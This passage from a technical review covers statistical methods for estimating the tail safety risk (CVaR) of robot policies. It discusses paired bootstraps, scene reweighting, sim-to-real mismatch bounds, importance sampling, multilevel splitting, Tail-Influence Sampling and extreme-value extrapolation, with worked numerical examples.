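| Half | 189 | 132 |
| All | 63 | 7 |

Without shared scenes, running each scene ten times reduces the number of scenes needed by only 56 and raises the total number of runs from 314 to 2,580. The last figure in the table is optimistic because the formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for seven scenes. The formula also assumes that a difficult scene adds the same cost for both policies. If a glass table interferes with only one robot's camera, the scene's difficulty doesn't cancel when the policies are compared. Gläßer and colleagues suggest sharing only some scenes, because developers can tune a robot to scenes they know in advance.

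CVaR needs a different method because the two policies may have their worst runs in different scenes. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) describes a paired bootstrap that works for any summary statistic. Both policies run from the same starting conditions with the same random seeds. The analyst then resamples the episode numbers 4,000 times, each time using the same sample for both policies and recalculating the difference between their scores. The result counts as significant if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero. If there are several runs per scene, the analyst should resample scene numbers instead. This interval applies only to the two policies tested, so it can't show that one training method is better than another.

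### The worst scene and the weight of each scene

Some evaluators may prefer to report the scene with the highest mean cost. This shows where the robot needs more work, and readers don't have to agree on how common the scene is. But it has the same weakness as the maximum over runs, because testing more scenes can raise the highest mean but never lower it.

With few runs per scene, the scene that looks worst may just have had unlucky runs. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of incurring a safety cost of 100 in every scene, so each scene has a true mean cost of 10. If an evaluator runs ten scenes ten times each, the highest measured mean will be 26 on average. Running that scene again and reporting only the new runs removes the bias.

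CVaR depends on how common each kind of scene is, so the choice of test scenes can affect whether a robot counts as tail-safe. Suppose a robot's runs have a safety cost of 50 in crowded corridors and zero elsewhere. If 5% of the test scenes are crowded corridors, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25 and the robot is tail-safe. At 6%, the CVaR is 30 and the robot fails. At 10%, the CVaR reaches 50, and adding more crowded corridors no longer changes it.

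Benchmarks often set this mix in a scene generator's settings. In the shelving arrangements that Gläßer and colleagues tested, half the shelf positions were empty, and door inserts outnumbered drawer inserts by about 2.5 to 1. A robot that pinches fingers only in drawers would have a smaller cost tail in those arrangements than in an office full of filing cabinets.

An analyst who knows the real mix of scenes can correct for it by weighting the runs. Suppose a test has 50 runs in crowded corridors and 50 elsewhere, but only 5% of real runs will be in crowded corridors. Each crowded run gets a weight of 0.05/50, or 0.001, and each other run gets 0.95/50, or 0.019. The analyst works down from the highest-cost run until the weights add up to α, then takes the weighted average of those runs' costs. For this robot, CVaR falls from 50 to 25. A benchmark that publishes the scene label of every run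 lets each buyer do this with their own mix.

### When the simulator is wrong

Reweighting can't help with events that the simulator gets wrong, such as a wet floor that it treats as dry. Vincent and colleagues extend their bounds to cover this. They assume a limit s on the mismatch:

$$F_{\text{sim}}(x)-F_{\text{real}}(x)\le s\quad\text{for every cost }x$$

where F(x) is the share of runs with a cost of x or less. In other words, the share of real runs above any given cost is at most s higher than in the simulator. (Vincent and colleagues call this limit α.) They then adjust each bound:

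- For the quantile at level 1 − α, use the upper limit for the quantile at level 1 − α + s.
- For a failure rate, add s to the upper limit.
- For the mean and CVaR, add s to the margin ε, the share of imaginary runs at the cost ceiling.

With α = 0.1, 95% confidence and a mismatch of 5 percentage points, the minimum number of test runs for a quantile rises from 29 to 59. With a mismatch of 10 points, no number of simulated runs is enough.

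CVaR is even more sensitive. With a cost ceiling of 1,000, even an unlimited number of simulated runs without any cost would leave an upper limit of

$$\frac{s\times 1000}{0.1}=10{,}000\,s$$

To certify a CVaR of 25, the engineer would need to know that the mismatch is at most 0.25 percentage points. A better formula can't remove this requirement, because if 0.25% of real runs reach the ceiling and no simulated runs do, the real CVaR is 25. If the simulator isn't this accurate, using 240,000 simulated runs instead of 1,200 makes little difference.

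Ignoring the mismatch can make a larger test less trustworthy. With 1,000 runs, an error of 2 percentage points reduces the guaranteed confidence of the CVaR limit from 95% to 50%. With 2,000 runs, the confidence falls to 20% because the extra runs bring the limit closer to the wrong answer. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a bound's precision and its robustness.

Vincent and colleagues tested the failure-rate adjustment by changing how much a simulated four-legged robot's starting state varied. They set the allowed mismatch, s, to 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, and the limit held with the stated confidence whenever the actual change in failure rate was within s. Both the "simulated" and "real" robots were simulations, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how large s should be for a real robot. They acknowledge that choosing s may be difficult.

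### Finding the main source of variation

Existing studies suggest that the main source of variation depends on the policy. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to put a ball in a basket and tested them on a real arm with ten fixed arrangements of objects. In twelve cases, he tested the same trained policy twice. The two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10, and the result changed in 40 of the 120 repeated trials. Chance alone would have changed about 44, so knowing the arrangement barely helped to predict the result.

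Cowling found a clear difference between training seeds, beyond this chance variation, for only two of the four kinds. Four seeds of the policy SmolVLA, trained on the same 50 demonstrations, succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10. In one Diffusion Policy comparison, one seed scored 6 out of 10 while the other scored 0 in both of its tests.

*WorldToken* (2026) compares 50 simulated policies in 25 pairs that differ only in training seed. The median gap in success rate between the two seeds was 1.7% of their average, but the largest was 25%. Repeated tests of the same policy, with the same episodes and random seeds, still varied by up to 14%. These results are for task success and may be different for safety cost.

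Splitting the variance by source is a common way to compare the sources. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) does this for tasks, algorithm settings, training seeds and episodes, and warns that a method that always fails has little variation between seeds to explain. The same would be true of a method that never has a safety cost. Variance also measures spread across the whole distribution, so its largest source may not have the most effect on the tail.

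The fractions in Tselishchev's proof give a more direct check. Suppose an evaluator tests ten training seeds in the same 100 scenes, with five runs of every combination. The pooled tail at α = 0.1 contains 500 of the 5,000 runs. If neither seeds nor scenes matter, each seed should account for about 50 of these runs and each scene for about 5. But all 500 could come from one bad policy, or from ten dangerous scenes with 50 runs each. The five runs of a combination should usually be in the tail together if a policy is dangerous only in particular scenes, but rarely if chance within a scene dominates.

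Part of this comparison needs no new rollouts. Tetteh and Fleming have already run every policy in the same 100 layouts, so publishing each run's cost with its seed and layout number would show whether the costs in every policy's tail come from the same layouts.

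## Finding the tail with fewer rollouts

Most random rollouts reveal little about the tail. For a policy whose runs cost 1,000 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, estimating CVaR to within a 5% standard error takes 39,600 random rollouts, about 39,200 of which have zero cost. An evaluator who knows roughly which conditions cause failures could test those conditions more often and use fewer rollouts. But these targeted tests deliberately oversample failures, so their plain average overstates the risk. They can also miss failures that the evaluator did not expect.

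### Aiming the tests and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* corrects the overstatement with weights, like the earlier correction for a test's mix of scenes. The evaluator needs two probabilities for every scene s: P(s), how often it occurs in normal use, and q(s), how often the test picks it. For any quantity f measured in a scene,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[f(s)]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\Big[\frac{P(s)}{q(s)}\,f(s)\Big]$$

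A scene that the test picks ten times as often as it occurs in use therefore counts a tenth as much. The formula holds if the test has some chance of picking every scene that can occur in use.

Suppose the disasters all happen on wet floors, which make up 2% of scenes, and half of the runs there cost 1,000. The evaluator makes half of the test scenes wet. On average, a test of 100 runs then looks like this:

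| Floor | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Runs costing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 50 | 25 |
| Dry | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 50 | 0 |

The 25 disasters have a combined weight of 1 out of 100, which gives the correct rate of 1% and a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. The standard error is 17% of the true value, compared with almost 100% for 100 random runs. Reducing it to 5% takes 1,200 runs, compared with 39,600 random runs.

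Now suppose the robot also drives into glass doors in 1% of dry scenes, again at a cost of 1,000. The true CVaR is 198. An evaluator who is sure that wet floors are the problem makes 95% of the test scenes wet, leaving about five dry scenes in a test of 100. In 95% of such tests, no glass-door accident occurs, and the estimated CVaR is about 100 with an apparent standard error of only 10%. In the other 5%, a single accident usually has a weight of 19.6, so it counts as about a fifth of all runs and the estimated CVaR jumps to 1,000.

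A common safeguard is to keep some ordinary random testing. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) pick a fraction ε of robot scenarios uniformly at random from a list and the rest according to a learned risk score. If all the scenarios on the list are equally common in use, no weight can exceed 1/ε. This limits the jumps, but the test still has to include a glass door to reveal the problem. He, Tian and colleagues warn that reweighting can't make up for scenarios missing from the test.

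Their weights depend only on the probabilities of scenarios, so the method also works for VLA policies that don't give a probability for each action. Targeting random events *within* a run is harder because the run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. For example, a weight of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a total weight of about 21,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adapts the sampling to the system's current state, and shows a case where it finds several kinds of failure while every ordinary random run is safe. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address the same difficulty in language models whose failures come from their own random outputs. They train a second model to produce the failure more often, and test the method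 on events as rare as one in a billion.

### Reaching a rare cost in stages

*Multilevel splitting*, a close relative of the engineering method *subset simulation*, doesn't require a guess about where failures happen. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For rising cost levels b₁ < b₂ < … < b_K,

$$\Pr(C>b_K)=\Pr(C>b_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(C>b_k\mid C>b_{k-1})$$

An evaluator might start with 1,000 random rollouts and keep the 100 with the highest cost. The lowest cost among those 100 sets the first level. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the 100 scenes, rejecting any change that brings the cost below the level, until there are 1,000 runs above it. The 100 highest-cost runs of these set the second level, and the process repeats. Each level is ten times rarer than the last, so the sixth is a one-in-a-million cost, reached after about 5,500 rollouts. *Bayesian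 Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) notes that the method needs only a model that turns inputs into outputs. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), researchers have used splitting on autonomous driving policies with many parameters.

The levels also give CVaR, because

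$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=q+\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_q^{b}\Pr(C>c)\,dc$$

where q is here the quantile at level 1 − α and b is the highest possible cost. At α = 0.1 the first 1,000 rollouts already reach the tail, so the later stages help only if very rare, very costly runs make up much of its average.

Splitting works well when cost builds up gradually, but it can miss sudden failures. Suppose a robot's cost exceeds 500 in one run out of 100,000 because it scrapes along furniture, and in one out of 10,000 because it suddenly drops a kettle. There is a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 rollouts includes a dropped kettle. If none does, the later stages make small changes to scenes with scraped furniture, and the estimate is likely to be about eleven times too low. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples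 at each level can make the estimate badly inaccurate.

Another version copies runs partway through if they seem likely to end with a high cost. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples more from partial outputs that seem likely to end in a failure. A robot evaluator could likewise save the simulator's state when cost starts to rise, continue from there several times, and split the original run's weight among the copies. This requires some randomness after the copying point, because with deterministic physics and action sampling turned off, every copy would end the same way.

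### Tail-Influence Sampling

Bourigault and colleagues aim at single steps instead of whole runs. In their method, Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS), one *query* places the simulator in a chosen state, takes one action, and records the reward and the next state. A calculation then combines the measured steps into complete runs, so the evaluator never has to wait for a whole disaster to unfold. They define the tail by low reward, but the method works the same way for high cost. It has five steps:

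1. Query every pair of state and action equally often. This pilot gives a rough estimate of how likely each outcome is.
2. Work backwards from the end of a run to calculate the distribution of total reward, including its quantile and CVaR.
3. For each pilot outcome, calculate how much it shifts the estimated CVaR, adding up its effects at every step where the pair can occur. The standard deviation of these shifts is the pair's influence score, σ_g.
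4. Divide the remaining queries according to the scores, with a small fraction λ spread evenly over all G pairs:

$$w_g=(1-\lambda)\frac{\sigma_g}{\sum_j\sigma_j}+\frac{\lambda}{G}$$

5. Discard the pilot and calculate CVaR from the new queries alone.

With n_g queries of pair g, the variance of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of σ_g²/n_g, which is smallest when n_g is proportional to σ_g. A pair scores high only if its outcomes vary and that variation affects the worst runs. A pair that occurs in every run but always has the same outcome scores zero.

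The pilot can miss a rare outcome, which can leave an important pair with too few queries. In one test, ten pairs mattered equally and each had a 1% chance of the worst outcome. With 40 queries per pair, the pilot missed that outcome in any given pair 67% of the time. The mean squared error of TIS (the average squared distance from the true CVaR) was 5.4 times that of an even split. When only one pair mattered, the ratio was 0.22.

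To guard against this, Bourigault and colleagues average the TIS shares with shares based on how often the policy is expected to visit each pair. Every pair keeps at least half of the share either rule would give it, so the approximate variance is at most twice that of the better rule. The safeguard lowered one ratio from 5.4 to 2.0 but raised another from 0.22 to 0.37. It doesn't help with a pair that gets too small a share under both rules.

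Their main test on a standard control task uses CliffWalking, in which a walker crosses a grid of 48 squares along the edge of a cliff. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. A fall sends it back to the start. The policy walks right beside the edge, and a run lasts 20 steps. With 149 pairs and 400 queries per pair, the budget is 59,600 steps, or 2,980 complete rollouts. The table gives the errors for CVaR at α = 0.1, on a scale where each fall lowers the total reward by about 1:

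| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Even split of queries | 0.2169 |
| Complete rollouts | 0.0080 |
| Queries by estimated visits | 0.0032 |
| Queries by influence on the mean | 0.0023 |
| TIS with safeguard | 0.0022 |
| TIS | 0.0019 |

TIS had an error 76% below that of complete rollouts with the same amount of simulation. Allocating queries by their influence on the *mean* would have reduced the error by 71%, so most of the gain comes from querying single steps and reusing the results wherever the same pair occurs. Targeting the tail helps less, and doesn't help at all when failures are rare enough that CVaR is just the mean rescaled. Splitting queries evenly gave an error 27 times that of complete rollouts, so being able to reset the simulator is of little use without a good way to choose the states. The theory behind TIS applies to very large numbers of queries and doesn't give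 an upper limit on CVaR for a particular test.

### From 48 squares to a camera image

TIS requires a simulator that can be reset to chosen states, and a finite set of states that determine what is likely to happen next. The first requirement is realistic for a VLA policy because physics simulators can usually save and restore their state, though engineers would also have to restore any memory or planned actions inside the policy.

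The second requirement is much harder to meet. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and two rollouts almost never produce identical images. Results from one state therefore can't be reused in another, which removes the main source of the gain on CliffWalking. Engineers could reuse results by grouping states into stages such as "reaching for the cup" and "holding the cup". But the calculated CVaR could then be wrong even with unlimited queries, because what happens next might depend on details the grouping ignores, such as how firmly the gripper holds the cup.

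Bourigault and colleagues tested the method on large neural networks, but only on a simplified task in which language models answered multiple-choice questions and reviewed their own answers. Each state combined one of ten answers with one of nine confidence levels, and the prompts left out all history, so 91 prompts covered every situation. In the longest of the main tests, plain TIS had a larger error than an even split for two of the six models. TIS with the safeguard had less than a tenth of the even split's error for all six.

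A simpler use of the same idea needs only complete rollouts. If the evaluator can choose the type of scene, the best number of runs for type j is proportional to P_j s_j, where P_j is the type's share of scenes in deployment and s_j is the standard deviation of the cost above the quantile. Suppose crowded rooms are 5% of scenes with s = 200, and open rooms are 95% with s = 10. The products are 10 and 9.5, so each type should get about half of the runs. The variance of the estimate is less than a fifth of what it would be if the runs matched the deployment shares. This works for a VLA policy because the evaluator labels the scenes, and the policy can read images as usual. He et al. go further on the LIBERO tabletop tasks by giving their risk model 92 numbers from the simulator's internal state.

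### Lists of failures

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) searches for the boundary between conditions where a robot usually succeeds and those where it usually fails, whereas many testing tools aim only to find failures. The tool first ran a scripted pick-and-place program on a simulated Franka arm 10,000 times, spreading the runs evenly over eight parameters such as friction, object mass and the number of obstacles. It then identified the ranges of each of the five continuous parameters where the success rate was between 30% and 70%, and did another 10,000 runs inside those ranges.

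The robot succeeded in 33.3% of the first set, 63.9% of the second and 48.6% of the two combined. The policy was the same throughout, so the differences come from how the tool chose the conditions. None of these rates applies to a factory whose objects are mostly light and easy to grip. Kim publishes the ranges and sampling rules, so the factory can reweight the runs if it knows how often each condition occurs.

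The second set modestly improved a model that predicts failure from the conditions. Given one failed and one successful run, the model ranked the failed run as riskier 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4%. The search also requires a policy that sometimes succeeds. Kim tested seven VLA models on a separate set of 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every time, so there was no boundary between success and failure to map.

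In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) choose tests one at a time on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned the VLA policy π0 for three tasks and varied the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint. A statistical model predicts the score in every condition and selects the next test where a result would be most informative. To check the method, they ran all 2,331 valid combinations, at about a minute each, then simulated the selection using the recorded results. With a limit of 100 runs, the method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer runs than random testing to reach the same accuracy.

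The model predicts results for untested conditions, so an evaluator can average its predictions, weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use, even though the tests were not chosen at random. Estimating the tail is harder because the model smooths across neighbouring conditions, which can hide an isolated disaster, and because Liao and colleagues treat the policy's own randomness as negligible. They also score task progress, not safety cost.

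CVaR can't be calculated from a list of failures alone, because it also depends on how often the failing scenes occur in normal use. Suppose a search finds a set of scenes where a robot's runs cost 200, and runs everywhere else cost nothing. The search returns the same list however common those scenes are, but CVaR at α = 0.1 is 200 if they make up a tenth of runs in normal use and 0.2 if they make up one in 10,000.

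Even rough probabilities make the list more useful. Because costs are never negative, the failures found so far put a floor under CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{s\ \text{found}}P(s)\,c(s)$$

Here c(s) is the mean cost in scene s, and the scenes make up at most a fraction α of use. If a search finds scenes that account for 1% of use and have a mean cost of 500 each, CVaR is at least 50 whatever the costs in other scenes, so the policy exceeds a budget of 25. A search can therefore show that a policy is not tail-safe, but finding no such scenes doesn't show that it is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

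Engineers can also use the failures to improve the robot. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) samples many possible failures instead of optimising for the worst one, and uses them to adjust the design. In simulations that included multi-robot planning and power grids, this predicted failure modes better than existing adversarial methods. He et al. train a specialist policy on risky scenarios and switch to it when the predicted risk is high, which lowered failure rates by 8% to 25% on VLA benchmarks. However, Liao et al. found that collecting extra demonstrations where the robot scored lowest was no more effective than collecting them elsewhere.

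### Extrapolating past the worst run

An evaluator who can't afford more runs can fit a curve to the high costs already measured and extend it. The usual choice is the *generalised Pareto distribution*. For costs above a high threshold u, it assumes

$$\Pr(C-u>y\mid C>u)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative one gives a tail that ends at a maximum cost. A theorem in extreme-value statistics shows that this form is a good approximation for most continuous distributions once u is high enough. If q is the fitted quantile at level 1 − α and ξ is below 1,

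$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=q+\frac{\beta+\xi\,(q-u)}{1-\xi}$$

Suppose 20 of 200 runs cost more than 50 and the fitted scale is 40. CVaR at α = 0.01 depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | 99% quantile | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 117 | 132 |
| 0 | 142 | 182 |
| 0.3 | 183 | 297 |

With only 20 costs above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.22, so we could barely tell neighbouring rows apart from the data. Lowering the threshold would add data, but the curve might fit the extreme costs less well. The method also assumes independent runs, so repeats of the same few scenes provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

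When each step has a maximum cost, the time limit caps the total safety cost of an episode. The tail must end at that cap, so the evaluator should cut the fitted curve off there, even if the ξ estimated from the measured costs is positive. Costs may also cluster near the cap, because a robot stuck in a hazard keeps adding cost until time runs out. A smooth curve fitted to brief collisions can't predict this cluster, and a test of 100 runs could easily miss it. It is safer to count stuck runs separately and fit the curve to the rest, although the count still needs enough rollouts.

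### Combining simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated rollouts are cheap, but they may give the wrong costs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct them with a small number of real tests, each paired with a simulation of the same scene. One version of their estimate, written for cost, is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-S_i)$$

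The first term is the mean of N simulated costs, and the second is the average difference between real and simulated cost in the n pairs. If the simulated mean is 12 and the real costs average 3 more than the simulated costs they are paired with, the estimate is 15.

With many simulated runs, the remaining error comes mostly from the second term, so the simulator has to predict which scenes are difficult. If real and simulated costs have the same variance, the differences vary less than the real costs only when the correlation is above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real Franka arm with about 120 objects, using 60 pairs at a time. With a correlation of 0.72, their method needed over 25% fewer real tests to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. With 0.59 it needed over 20% fewer, and with −0.05 there was no reduction.

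A high success rate in simulation doesn't guarantee a useful correlation. One of Kim's VLA models succeeded in 97.65% of trials on LIBERO but in none of the 68 scenarios in another simulator. The scenes and cameras also differed, so the result can't be attributed to the physics alone.

Badithela and colleagues estimate only means, but their approach applies directly to exceedance rates, which are themselves means, and can be extended to CVaR. For CVaR, an evaluator can fix a value of q before the test, estimate an upper limit on the mean excess of cost over q, and insert it into the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. Any q gives a valid upper limit on CVaR, although a poor choice makes it loose. Badithela and colleagues also average 20 simulated runs for each real starting position to improve the correlation, which would have to change because averaging would smooth away the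 rare costly runs that matter here.

The number of real tests remains the main obstacle. Suppose the real robot's safety cost never exceeds its simulated twin's in 60 pairs. With 95% confidence, it would do so in at most 4.9% of scenes. If the cost in those scenes could reach a ceiling of 1,000, the real CVaR at α = 0.1 could be up to 487 higher than the simulated one. Lowering that margin to 25 takes 1,197 pairs in which the real cost is never higher. Certifying a perfect policy by counting, with no simulator, takes the same number of runs.

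Badithela and colleagues suggest that future work could choose real tests where the simulator is least accurate. This would require importance sampling weights again, since the average difference between real and simulated cost would otherwise be too large.
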